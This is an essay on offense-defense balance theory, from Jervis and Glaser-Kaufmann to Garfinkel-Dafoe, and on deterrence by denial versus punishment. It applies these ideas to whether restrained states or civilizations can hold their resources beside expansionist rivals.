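# Offense-Defense Balance and Whether Restrained Actors Can Hold What They Have

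## The argument against restraint and what it would mean to hold

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war and international security, compares the resources an attacker needs to take something with the resources its owner needs to keep it. Strong walls can let a small garrison keep out a large army with poor siege guns, but the same walls stop protecting the garrison once the guns improve. Scholars mostly apply the concept to states and their armies. A smaller group of writers on the long-term future has used it to ask whether a state, group or civilization that declines to expand can survive beside others that keep expanding.

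Several of these writers suspect that it cannot. Their reasoning, the selection argument, runs as follows:

1. Actors differ in how much they expand, and the difference persists from one generation to the next.
2. Expansion brings power, in the form of land, energy, people, money and weapons.
3. Powerful actors take what others have, or crowd them out by getting first to what others would have used.
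4. So the long run belongs to whoever expands most, and restraint defeats itself.

In this argument, an expansionist actor takes unclaimed resources, other people's resources, or both, whenever it benefits from doing so. A restrained actor could expand but chooses not to. It may still build weapons and invent things.

### How the argument developed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gave a formal version of the argument while trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens. It models interstellar colonization as an economic process in which "seeds" (small craft) land at "oases" such as stars, use the resources there to grow, and launch more seeds. In each generation, colonists travel a distance x in time T, and G seeds from each oasis survive to reach the next stop. At the leading edge of the wave, colonists behave as though they were maximizing their speed, x/T, on the condition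 that G is at least 1. If a group at the front could more than replace itself, some of its members could trade the surplus for a little extra speed and pull ahead. After enough generations, the edge contains only colonists who have traded all their surplus for speed, and on average one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

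Hanson assumed that the first seed to land at an oasis keeps it, and he set aside any differences in how hard an oasis is to defend. Nobody in his model takes an oasis from anyone else, so slower colonists lose only because others reach the unowned ones first. The result also depends on a great many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many rounds to act. If settlers instead cross very long distances in a few jumps, competition might push them toward different strategies.

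Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied similar reasoning to society at home. Suppose some agents, which he called eudaemonic, keep up love, art, play and conscious experience for their own sake, while others give up whatever does not help them multiply. He assumed the second group is more efficient, so it grows even if it starts as a small minority. A country cannot escape this by regulating its own citizens, because selection then resumes among countries, and those that maximize output pull ahead. Restrained countries that foresee this may drop their restraint before anyone attacks them. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could keep this process in check.

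That conclusion has two qualifications. Bostrom offered the scenario to weaken confidence that progress is automatic, not as a prediction. He also grants that the less efficient side might well survive an open struggle over resources, since people, unlike competing plants, can form alliances and make a deal with the eventual winners.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the feared outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The world must end up persistently and significantly different from what its dominant actors would have chosen. By this definition, an evolutionary future could be good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied, as well as competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election.

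The historical example is farming. A given area of land yields more food to farmers than to foragers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice. This is one plausible reading of the evidence, and Assadi claims no more than that. He conceded in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that no memoirs survive in which people explain why they became farmers against their wishes. The example still fits the premises closely, because ways of life differed, farming supported larger populations, and larger populations took land.

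Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future, and derives a minimum probability for it from the chance that all three fail:

- A world government could ban practices that pay off in competition but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same by agreement. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey did this on a small scale in the 1970s, when they limited licenses, rotated boats through numbered spots and policed the scheme themselves.
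- A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors.

World government and coordination both require rivals to submit or consent. Defense requires neither, which matters most when a rival will not bargain. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, all sides lose, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. In the other kind, some values may have a built-in disadvantage. That would refute what Carlsmith, following Paul Christiano, calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that actors with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so have no inherent disadvantage.

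Carlsmith's main candidate for such a handicap is competition with locust-like values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust-like actor would burn a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner, while an actor that wanted the galaxy for some further purpose would not. The locust-like actor also has no reason to sign a treaty against doing so. This rules out coordination, one of the options on Assadi's list, and leaves a government strong enough to suppress the rival or a defense strong enough to keep it out. Carlsmith thinks such a government may be necessary but finds it frightening, because an authority able to forbid a set of values could become totalitarian or stagnate. Much of the appeal of defense is that it could avoid these dangers.

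### What a defensive advantage would change

Assadi offers the people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as a possible precedent, saying only that they "might be an example". Farmers gradually displaced foragers from the arable land of the major continents, but they could not have competed with foragers on the most remote islands until they could navigate the ocean well enough to get there. Some Andamanese still keep to their old way of life.

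The case is rather weak evidence about defense. The sea stopped attackers from arriving; the islanders did not repel them using fewer resources than the attackers used. Better ships, which the islanders had no part in building and could not prevent, could remove that protection at any time. The case does show, more modestly, that a way of life can last for a very long time after it has become uncompetitive, provided competitors cannot reach it.

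A defensive advantage doesn't affect the first two premises of the selection argument, because actors still differ and expansion still brings power. It contradicts only part of the third. A powerful neighbor now loses more than it gains by taking someone else's land, but it can still be the first to claim whatever nobody owns.

Hanson's later paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), supports this. It assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself for much less than an invader would have to spend, so its first colonists can repel invaders indefinitely. The race at the frontier continues unchanged, since the racers are competing for undefended oases. Behind the frontier, defense does make a difference, because who lives in a region long after the wave has passed depends on which early colonists left someone behind to develop it. The race selects only weakly against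 leaving someone behind, so the settled interior has room for unhurried ways of life, for those whose ancestors got there in time. Hanson gave the whole picture at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants.

Assadi similarly conceded on the Hear This Idea podcast that the actors most obsessed with grabbing stars could end up with most of them, even if whoever grabbed a star kept it forever and nobody was allowed to use violence. Assadi credits Carl Shulman and Christiano with the reply that others could prevent this by grabbing just as hard at first and turning to their own purposes once they are safe.

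### Four kinds of restraint

People use the word restraint for at least four policies. An actor may refuse to conquer what others already have. It may refuse to claim empty land or unsettled stars, leaving them to whoever wants them. It may refuse to arm. Or it may refuse to develop technology, including technology that its rivals are developing. Carlsmith lists limits on space colonization, growth, technical progress and military build-up that an authority might impose on everyone to contain locust-like values. An actor can also adopt any of these limits alone, but then it bears the risks alone.

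These policies need separate treatment because a defensive advantage affects each very differently. Where defense is strong, an actor that refuses to conquer gives up little, since conquest would have used more resources than it gained. Refusing to claim doesn't endanger what the actor already has, but its place in the world shrinks. A favorable balance reduces the defenses an actor needs, but one that refuses to arm still needs some. Hanson's secure oases, for example, have economies behind them and can fight. Only an actor with an ocean around it, or a protector, can do without defenses of its own.

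Refusing to develop technology may be the most dangerous of the four, because the offense-defense balance depends on technology. If an actor stops inventing, others decide how long its defenses will work. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for an actor that gives up conquest, and perhaps new claims, but keeps its arms and continues its research.

### Holding what one has and keeping one's share

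Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which an actor can be outcompeted. It can lose the resources it started with and eventually die out, or it can survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world's population and wealth falls steadily toward zero. In the rest of this discussion, an actor holds if it avoids the first outcome by keeping control of what it already has, even if it fails at the much harder aim of keeping its share.

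Suppose two states have 100 farms each, beside an empty plain with room for 1,800 more. One state settles the whole plain and the other leaves it alone. The restrained state still has its 100 farms, but its share of all farms has fallen from a half to a twentieth.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the restrained state wanted. Bostrom calls the equivalent outcome a disaster even if nobody ever touches the original holdings, because the expansionists use up resources that could have served better purposes. Anyone who cares how the whole plain is used has to agree. But a community that only wanted to live in its own way on its own land has lost nothing so far, and for that community, secure property is enough to answer the selection argument.

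But an actor's share of resources affects whether it can hold what it has, and most of the danger comes from this connection. The expansionist now has 1,900 farms. If it puts a tenth of its produce into war and the restrained state puts a fifth into defense, the expansionist uses the output of 190 farms against the restrained state's 20. The small state survives only if taking its land takes more than nine and a half times as much produce as protecting it. The gap stops widening in this example because the plain is full. Where unclaimed resources keep turning up, it keeps widening, and no fixed advantage for the defender would be enough forever. For much the same reason, Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could stop their competitors from expropriating them in the long run, though he noted that strict enforcement of property rights might limit the damage to resources they had never owned.

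### Keeping attackers out and keeping them afraid

Conditions are defense-dominant when the balance favors defense so heavily that even a much weaker defender keeps what it has. Strong defenses also discourage attacks, since an attacker who expects to fail has little reason to try. This is called deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in return, whether or not the attack succeeds.

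Two examples in the Hear This Idea interview show the difference, although the interview does not use these terms. In the first, farmers cannot reach a remote island. In the second, every state owns an antimatter bomb that can destroy the planet, and an invader goes home rather than risk the threatened state using it. Both arrangements leave the holder free to live as it likes. But the bomb would not physically stop soldiers at the border, and Assadi relays researcher Lukas Finnveden's remark that it is odd to call such a weapon defensive.

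A bomb protects its owner only while the attacker believes the owner would use it, whereas an ocean protects islanders even if the attacker thinks they are timid. With less absolute weapons, enough must also be able to survive a surprise attack for the owner to strike back (a second-strike capability).

### What a judge of any case has to ask

Judging whether a particular restrained actor is secure requires answering four questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

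1. What does the actor hold, and what would count as losing it? It may be territory, a stock of resources or a way of life. If the actor insists on a constant share of everything that anyone will ever own, defending its borders will not be enough.
2. Against whom? A rival that wants the farms intact will compare their value with the cost of taking them. A rival with locust-like values may refuse every treaty and still fail to get in. In both cases the judge needs to know how much larger the rival is likely to become.
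3. For how long? An advantage that lasts a century may be ample for a government and useless to a civilization that means to last a million years. Assadi accordingly asks for a defensive advantage that is stable as well as strong.
4. By what means? The actor may rely on denial, on punishment, on allies or on plain distance, and it makes a great difference whether it controls those means itself or merely benefits from them, as the Andamanese benefited from the sea.

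## Estimating whether attack or defense has the advantage

In the example of the two farming states, the smaller one is safe only if attack costs more than nine and a half times as much as defense. Political scientists have argued for decades over how to estimate this ratio, and a few think the attempt is hopeless.

### Jervis's two questions

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) set out much of the framework that scholars still use. A security dilemma arises when the steps one actor takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Two states that both want to be left alone can therefore frighten each other into an arms race.

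Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to defend one's own. A purely defensive weapon can keep others out but cannot be used to enter their territory. Forts are the clearest example. Russia's railways are another, because their gauge was wider than that of neighboring countries, which made it harder to supply an army across the border in either direction.

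The answers combine into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that only want safety buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | The security dilemma remains, but states of similar strength can usually all be safe at once. Jervis thought this fitted most periods of history best. |
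| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and they get some warning when others arm for attack. | Doubly stable. Europe could have had this in the decade before 1914 if its leaders had understood their own weapons. |

Jervis's description of the doubly dangerous world is close to the selection argument. States there grow and shrink rapidly, and a state can hardly keep its size and influence without trying to increase them. Where defense dominates, he expected small, weak states to hold off larger ones, or at least to make themselves not worth conquering. His strongest claim, that aggression becomes next to impossible, applies only to states of roughly equal size, which the two states in the farming example are not.

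He also describes a drawback of expansion that is missing from the selection argument. As an island, Britain could be fairly relaxed about its neighbors. Once it held India, it had to worry about Russia in Central Asia, and then about South Africa and Egypt, because they lay on the sea routes. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India. An actor that does not expand has fewer places to defend. An expanding rival may have a much larger war budget, but it cannot spend all of it on one border.

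### Putting a number on the advantage

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as a cost ratio, k, which is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million worth of forces to overcome $1 million worth of defenses, k is 3.

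The definition assumes the attacker's goal is to take territory, so the ratio doesn't measure how cheaply the attacker could burn down a city. It fixes the defender's spending at the cost of the forces actually deployed. It also assumes both sides use their forces about as well as anyone could, so a general's blunders don't count as part of the balance. The ratio leaves out wealth, so whether the attacker can afford the attack has to be estimated separately.

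In Jervis's account, geography and technology do the most to determine whether attack or defense has the advantage. An army crossing a river or a mountain pass can send only a few soldiers over at a time, while the defender can gather all its forces on the far side. States can sometimes create a similar effect by treaty. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms would have made it hard for either fleet to fight near the other's home waters.

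Stephen Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), defines the balance more broadly, also including military doctrine, the structure of a society and its diplomatic arrangements, such as defensive alliances. Allies affect whether a small state survives, but they are less permanent than terrain because an ally may leave after an election. It is safer to estimate the ratio twice, once with allies and once without, because the difference shows how much of the holder's security depends on other people's decisions.

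Comparing weapon prices is not enough to show whether attack or defense has the advantage. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defense, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank worth half a million dollars. Further study of the war cast doubt on this, and Jervis concluded that no firm judgment was possible. The price comparison leaves out the missiles that miss, and the artillery and infantry that attackers use against missile crews. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda are similarly cautious about drones in the defense of Taiwan. They argue that drones can wear down an invader and complicate its supply, but that the advantage depends on buying them cheaply, keeping production going and adapting military doctrine to them.

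### When a favorable ratio is too small

Even a correct estimate of k does not say how likely the holder is to survive. Economists who study conflict use a contest success function for this, a formula that turns the two sides' spending into the attacker's chance of winning. One common form, with the defender's advantage added, is:

p = A^m / (A^m + (kD)^m)

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, A is the attacker's spending, D is the defender's spending, and k is the cost ratio. The exponent m measures how decisive superiority is. When m is low, luck matters a great deal and the weaker side often wins. When m is high, the side with the greater effective strength nearly always wins. With k at 3, the attacker's chances are:

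| Attacker's spending | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the defender's | 25% | 3.6% |
| Three times the defender's | 50% | 50% |
| Six times the defender's | 67% | 89% |

If each dollar of defense is worth three of offense, a defender is fairly safe against an attacker that spends the same amount, especially when superiority is decisive. Against an attacker that spends six times as much, as in the bottom row, the defender will probably lose, and decisiveness lowers its chances further. Defense still has the advantage per dollar in that case, but the defender spends too little for a threefold advantage to close the gap.

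The formula also shows that the threshold of nine and a half in the farming example was too low, because at that ratio the restrained state has an even chance of losing its land. Reducing the attacker's chance to 10% would require a k of about 20 if m is 3, or about 86 if m is 1. The required k is higher still if the attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 3.6% chance of success that can try twenty times, each time from the same starting position, has a better than even chance of winning at least once. An attacker usually loses too much in a failed invasion to do this, but it may lose very little in a failed raid or a failed attempt to break into a computer.

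Nobody knows m for a real border before a war, so the percentages are only illustrations. The comparison between the defender's advantage and the attacker's lead in spending still applies to real borders. Anyone who has estimated only the defender's advantage also needs to estimate the attacker's lead, which can change as the attacker grows.

### Why the ratio changes with the scale of spending

A single value of k implies that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019) shows why this is often false. In its models, when both sides increase spending together, the growth first helps the attacker and later the defender.

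Their main example is a ground invasion in which the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker masses its troops at as few points as it can. One unit is the most troops that can fight at one point without getting in each other's way. To break through, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at the point it attacks.

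Suppose each army has one unit. The attacker sends all of it to a single point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. Overcoming those defenders uses up a fifth of a unit, and the remaining 0.8 gets through. With two units on each side, the attacker gets 1.2 units through at two points. With four on each side, only 0.8 gets through, and with five, nothing does. As both armies first grow, the attacker can send more troops through weakly held points. As they grow further, the defender fills the gaps, and the attacker cannot fit enough extra troops into any one place to make up for it.

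Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with two episodes from the Second World War. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. A wall across half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, so if both countries had spent twice as much, the defense might have done considerably better. In 1944 the Allies deceived the Germans into spreading their forces over many possible landing sites, then concentrated their own on five beaches in Normandy. Sword Beach was already congested during the landings. With far larger armies on both sides, the Germans could have held every site they thought plausible, while the Allies could not have landed many more troops on the beaches.

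The same pattern appears in a model of software in which an attacker and a defender search independently for a program's ten undiscovered flaws. The attacker can exploit only the flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, since the two will rarely find the same one. If each finds five, the attacker averages 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Real networks keep acquiring new flaws, so a defender may never find them all.

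In these models, whether defense has the advantage depends mainly on two conditions. The defender must win wherever it has invested as much as it usefully can, and it must be able to invest that much everywhere the attacker might strike. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor stops the missile it aims at 80% of the time, and every missile that gets past hits its target. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. A ship could in principle surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but they would collide or interfere with each other before they were dense enough to form one. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might do better, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. In 2019 they called this plausible but far from certain.

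In the invasion model, unlike in the contest success function, enough money does not always give the attacker good odds. Once the defender has its five units in place, the attacker cannot break through, however many troops it has, because it can attack each point with only one unit. A restrained actor with a short border might therefore be safe from a neighbor many times its size, provided that it can afford to cover the whole border.

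The model describes only a single round of fighting, with no reinforcements or later waves of attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they had not explored this in depth, and the pattern concerns two sides that grow together. A much richer attacker could keep sending new units against defenders who have no replacements. So a covered border adds the most safety where the defender can also replace its losses, or where the attacker would lose so much in a failed attack that it wouldn't try again.

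### The dispute over measurement

Some scholars doubt that these estimates are meaningful. Jack Levy objected in 1984 that writers had used the term "offense-defense balance" for too many things, including the ease of conquest, the features of particular weapons and the incentive to strike first, so its meaning could change partway through an argument. Later scholars have largely accepted the complaint and narrowed the term. Glaser and Kaufmann treat the first-strike incentive as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which exists only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. This answers Levy fairly well, but it rules out a single estimate for a whole era.

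Stephen Biddle raises a harder objection, that the way an army uses its forces often matters more than what it owns. In the spring of 1918, German troops used much the same weapons as before to break through trench lines of a kind that had stopped attackers for years. They had changed their tactics, and parts of the British defense were badly laid out. A ratio calculated from equipment and terrain can therefore be far off. Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption that both armies are competent is reasonable for comparing one period or border with another. It is much less suitable for judging whether a particular state is secure, because that state's army may not be competent. Such a judgment has to account for the actual skill of both armies, including the chance that the attacker learns faster.

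Keir Lieber tested two popular rules, that mobility favors attack and firepower favors defense, against the history of railways, artillery, rifles and tanks. He found weak support for them and little sign that shifts in the balance explained when states chose war. James Fearon has questioned the link to war on theoretical grounds. Garfinkel and Dafoe report his argument that an advantage for attack on land might make the results of war more variable, which might lead cautious leaders to avoid war. In *Introduction*, a tribute to Jervis, Gavin recalls being surprised to realize that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

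These are serious problems for a theory of why wars happen, but they matter less for whether a restrained actor can hold what it has, which depends on what would happen if someone attacked. A state might go unattacked for a century beside a neighbor that could easily conquer it, while another repels repeated invasions. Formal theorists have accordingly kept the balance as one variable among several. Trager's *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) extends a model of Fearon's to examine what changes as the balance shifts, including for states that care more about the present than the future. But modelers can choose any value for the variable, and Biddle's objection still applies to anyone who has to estimate it for a real border. They can honestly give only a range, and a restrained actor should plan for the end less favorable to defense.

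### Common mistakes

Many estimates go wrong by sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones and counting each kind. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, but a well-placed French reserve of tanks would have been the best way to stop it. Anti-aircraft missiles have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected that once Germany fortified its western border, France could no longer rescue countries in Central Europe. Jervis still thought the distinction useful, since a state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them would threaten nobody.

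Averaging across different kinds of warfare is another mistake. In 1914 the armies of Europe attacked because their commanders believed in the offensive, while the navies prepared to defend themselves because they knew what submarines, mines and coastal guns would do to an attacking fleet. An average of land and sea would have been inaccurate for both. It would also have been useless to a state trying to hold what it had, since an attacker picks the route where defense is weakest.

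Leaders in 1914 believed that attack had the advantage on land, and trench warfare soon showed that they were wrong. They had seen Bismarck's quick, easy victories in the previous century and expected more of the same. After the war, leaders expected stalemate, and Britain and France armed for one while Germany looked for a way around it. A few months into the next war, the French prime minister described the western front as deadlocked. Germany broke through in the spring of 1940. Van Evera holds that an advantage for attack is more often imagined than real, which suggests that states overrate attack more often than defense. Overrating defense is still the worse error for a restrained actor, because it may lose everything it meant to keep. A state that overrates attack may start or join a war it could have avoided. The rival's beliefs also matter, because a rival that wrongly expects an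 easy victory may invade even when defense has the advantage, and the restrained actor then has to fight.

Finally, people often treat the ability to do damage as the ability to capture territory. A missile that gets past a ship's defenses can sink the ship, but this doesn't gain the attacker any land. Similarly, a country may be unable to protect its cities from bombardment and still have a border that no army can cross. The border matters more if its rival wants farms and factories in working order, but a strong border is not enough if the rival is content to see them destroyed or can obtain them by threatening to destroy them.

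## Choosing between blocking an attack and punishing it

In a 1959 monograph, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial (blocking an attack) from deterrence by punishment (hurting the attacker in return). His *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) included both in a general account of how states should choose their forces.

Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defense, which reduces the enemy's ability to do damage or take things. An army that can hold the border deters an attack and can defend against one if it comes. A force built for punishment mostly just deters. Snyder conceded that blocking and punishing overlap, since an army that blocks an invasion also kills invaders.

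The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar contrast in "The Diplomacy of Violence," a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He pointed out that force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but the power to hurt works only on a victim with something to lose. To use it, the defender has to know what the attacker treasures, and the attacker has to understand which behavior will be punished. Denial requires none of this, which is an advantage against a rival whose values are unfamiliar or whose leaders don't listen.

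### The attacker's calculation

A simple rule shows how the two methods work. An attacker goes ahead if

pV − C − qR > 0

p is the chance of success, V the value of the prize, C the cost of fighting, q the chance of retaliation, and R the harm retaliation would do. Only the attacker's own estimates of these count. Retaliation may come whether or not the attack succeeds, so p does not affect the last term.

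Suppose the prize is worth 100, fighting costs 20, and the attacker expects an even chance of success and no retaliation. The attack is worth 50 − 20 = +30. Better defenses that cut p to 0.15 bring this down to 15 − 20 = −5. If the defender instead leaves p alone and threatens harm of 200, which the attacker thinks has a 20% chance of coming, the result is 50 − 20 − 40 = −10. Either method prevents the attack, but neither has much to spare:

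| | No deterrent | Denial | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | +30 | −5 | −10 |
| **Attacker doubts the deterrent** (puts p at 0.25, or q at 0.1) | +30 | +5 | +10 |
| **Prize is worth 150** | +55 | +2.5 | +15 |

Punishment fails to deter here once the attacker believes the chance of retaliation is below 15%, and denial fails once the attacker believes its own chance of success is above 20%. Raising the prize's value by 10 adds 5 to the attacker's expected gain under punishment but only 1.5 under denial, because under denial the attack will probably fail.

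Even with this level of denial, an attack is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 133. A review in per Concordiam's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* says more generally that a highly motivated attacker may go ahead despite a high likelihood of failure, which is why strategists often link denial to punishment. With both in place, the attack in the example is worth −45, and the prize would have to exceed 400 to make it worthwhile.

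The zero in the rule also rests on the unstated assumption that the attacker loses nothing by not attacking. A ruler who expects to be overthrown unless he wins a war may prefer an attack worth −5 to peace.

### What each method costs

Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, worked out how a defender should divide a fixed military budget between blocking an attack and punishing it. The attacker's chance of winning follows much the same contest formula as in the previous section. Military superiority is fairly decisive and defense has no built-in advantage, so a very small army barely improves the defender's chances. Nakao reasons that even a very weak party can seriously harm civilians, so each unit spent on punishment adds the same amount of harm to the attacker.

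In Nakao's numerical example, the attacker has two units of military strength. A defender with less than about 1.5 units does best to spend everything on punishment. A defender with between 1.5 and 2.9 units should spend everything on denial, and one with more than 2.9 should put the surplus into punishment. Nakao suggests North Korea as an example of the weakest group; Germany, Italy and Japan as examples of the middle group; and the permanent members of the UN Security Council as examples of the strongest.

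This result assumes the attacker is certain that punishment will follow, so it may be less bad for a restrained actor with a much larger neighbor than it seems. If the attacker sees only a 20% chance of punishment, as above, denial becomes the better choice at about 0.6 units instead of 1.5. Denial also does better when defense has the advantage. With a cost ratio of 3, a defender with 1.4 units keeps the peace about 90% of the time through denial, compared with 28% through punishment, even when the attacker fully believes the threat.

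In this example, a defender with a tenth of its rival's strength is in trouble whether it tries to block an attack or punish it. A cheap means of punishment that does enormous harm could rescue the defender, which is a large part of the attraction of nuclear weapons.

### Which threat an attacker will believe

Schelling begins *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, by observing that nobody doubts a country will fight for its own territory. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had needed to deliberate over whether that was the right policy. Promises to fight for somebody else are much harder to believe. A restrained actor mostly needs to promise to defend its own territory, so it starts with an advantage.

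That advantage applies much more to resisting an attack than to punishing it afterward. Once an invader has won, striking its cities recovers nothing and may provoke something worse. Zagare (2023) argues that the classical theory of deterrence is inconsistent on this point, because it assumes that governments are rational when they are being deterred but irrational when they are deterring others. For the threat of punishment to work, the attacker has to expect the defender to retaliate vindictively, even though retaliation would no longer make sense by then.

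Schelling illustrates the problem with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who carries explosives in his coat and keeps his hand on the detonator. The London police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up. A community with a reputation for being mild and reasonable will find it hard to make such a threat believable, and Schelling thought that becoming fanatical was a great sacrifice to make for a convincing threat.

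He recommended commitment instead, which means making it impossible to avoid reacting. A general who burns the bridge behind his army no longer has to persuade the enemy that he won't retreat. The method suits denial, since troops with nowhere to go will defend themselves. But a government that wants to make retaliation equally automatic has to give up control over a decision that could destroy it.

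Denial is also easier to demonstrate than punishment, because a state can show its defenses in exercises but can't easily show that it would be willing to punish an attack later (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023, *Beyond deterrence*). Defenses work without anyone having to identify the attacker, which can be difficult with computer attacks, and they remain useful if deterrence fails. But an enemy can study visible defenses for gaps, as Germany did with the Maginot Line.

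When a small state relies on a protector's threat to punish an attacker, its local defenses can strengthen or weaken that threat. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, describes Snyder's view that some local defense makes the threat more believable, because it stops the attacker from finishing the conquest before the protector reacts. Very large local defenses can make it less believable, because they suggest that the protector wants to avoid using its heaviest weapons. Snyder put the turning point for NATO at around forty divisions. West European governments were wary of American requests for larger conventional armies partly for this reason. A restrained actor that doubts its protector should probably build the defenses anyway, because it can still use them if the protector stays out.

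### Small encroachments

An attacker can take what it wants a little at a time. Schelling calls this "salami tactics" and compares it to a child told not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and is soon swimming out of sight without ever having clearly disobeyed.

Threats of punishment are poor at deterring an attacker who takes territory in small pieces. Suppose a poorly guarded strip of land is worth 10, the attacker would lose 1 in the attempt to take it, and the attempt would succeed with a probability of 0.9. The defender still threatens harm of 200, but the attacker sees only a 2% chance of such a drastic response to a small theft. The attack is worth 9 − 1 − 4 = +4, and ten such strips make up the original prize. If guards cut the chance of success to 5%, the attack would be worth −0.5 even without a threat of punishment.

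Once the attacker has taken the strip, the defender's task becomes harder. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) argues that quick land grabs and China's gradual militarization of maritime zones turn deterrence into what Schelling called compellence, making an opponent do something, such as withdraw. To compel, the defender has to set a deadline and specify how far the opponent must move, and usually has to act first. Deterrence only requires the opponent to stay where it is.

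Denial helps only if the defenses are where the encroachment happens. A country that plans to wear invaders down deep inside its territory may do well against a full invasion and still lose its border villages one at a time. A blockade can avoid border defenses. Schelling notes that a blockade does little on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is no obvious moment to retaliate. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers are more useful against a blockade than a strong border or a threat of terrible punishment.

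### How neighbors see it, and what it asks of the actor

Schelling pictures deterrence as digging in or laying a minefield and then waiting, which need not provoke anyone. Weapons for punishment have to be able to reach the other side's territory, so they could also be used to start a war. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* draws a comparable distinction for American forces abroad, in which the ability to reinforce quickly signals denial and extra strike forces signal punishment.

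Denial can also involve attacking. Zilincik and Sweijs count any strategy that frustrates an enemy's military power as denial, including Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967 and its repeated campaigns to wear down Hamas. A restrained actor that wants to reassure its neighbors therefore has to choose forms of denial that operate mainly on its own territory.

Punishment also raises a moral problem because, in its purest form, it threatens people who did not order the attack. Schelling calls exploiting the power to hurt "vicious diplomacy". An actor that refuses to conquer because it objects to harming others may be unable to make such a threat sincerely, and a bluff is hard to keep up when citizens openly debate whether they would carry it out. Threatening only military bases or the attacker's trade would ease the moral objection but would usually reduce R.

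Denial also raises moral problems. It may require conscription, it puts the fighting among the defender's own people, and if it fails to deter, soldiers on both sides die. A successful threat of punishment kills nobody. Most restrained actors will still find these objections weaker than the objections to punishment, because their values already permit resisting an invader.

### Small states that relied on denial

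The Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939. Finnish troops used the forests and the winter to inflict far heavier losses than they suffered, but they were close to exhaustion by March 1940, when Finland gave up Karelia in return for peace. It kept its independence and its political system. After the Second World War, Finland built a territorial defense based on conscription and a large reserve, and nobody invaded. During the Cold War it also took great care not to antagonize Moscow. Finland joined NATO in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that its leaders no longer wanted to rely on denial alone.

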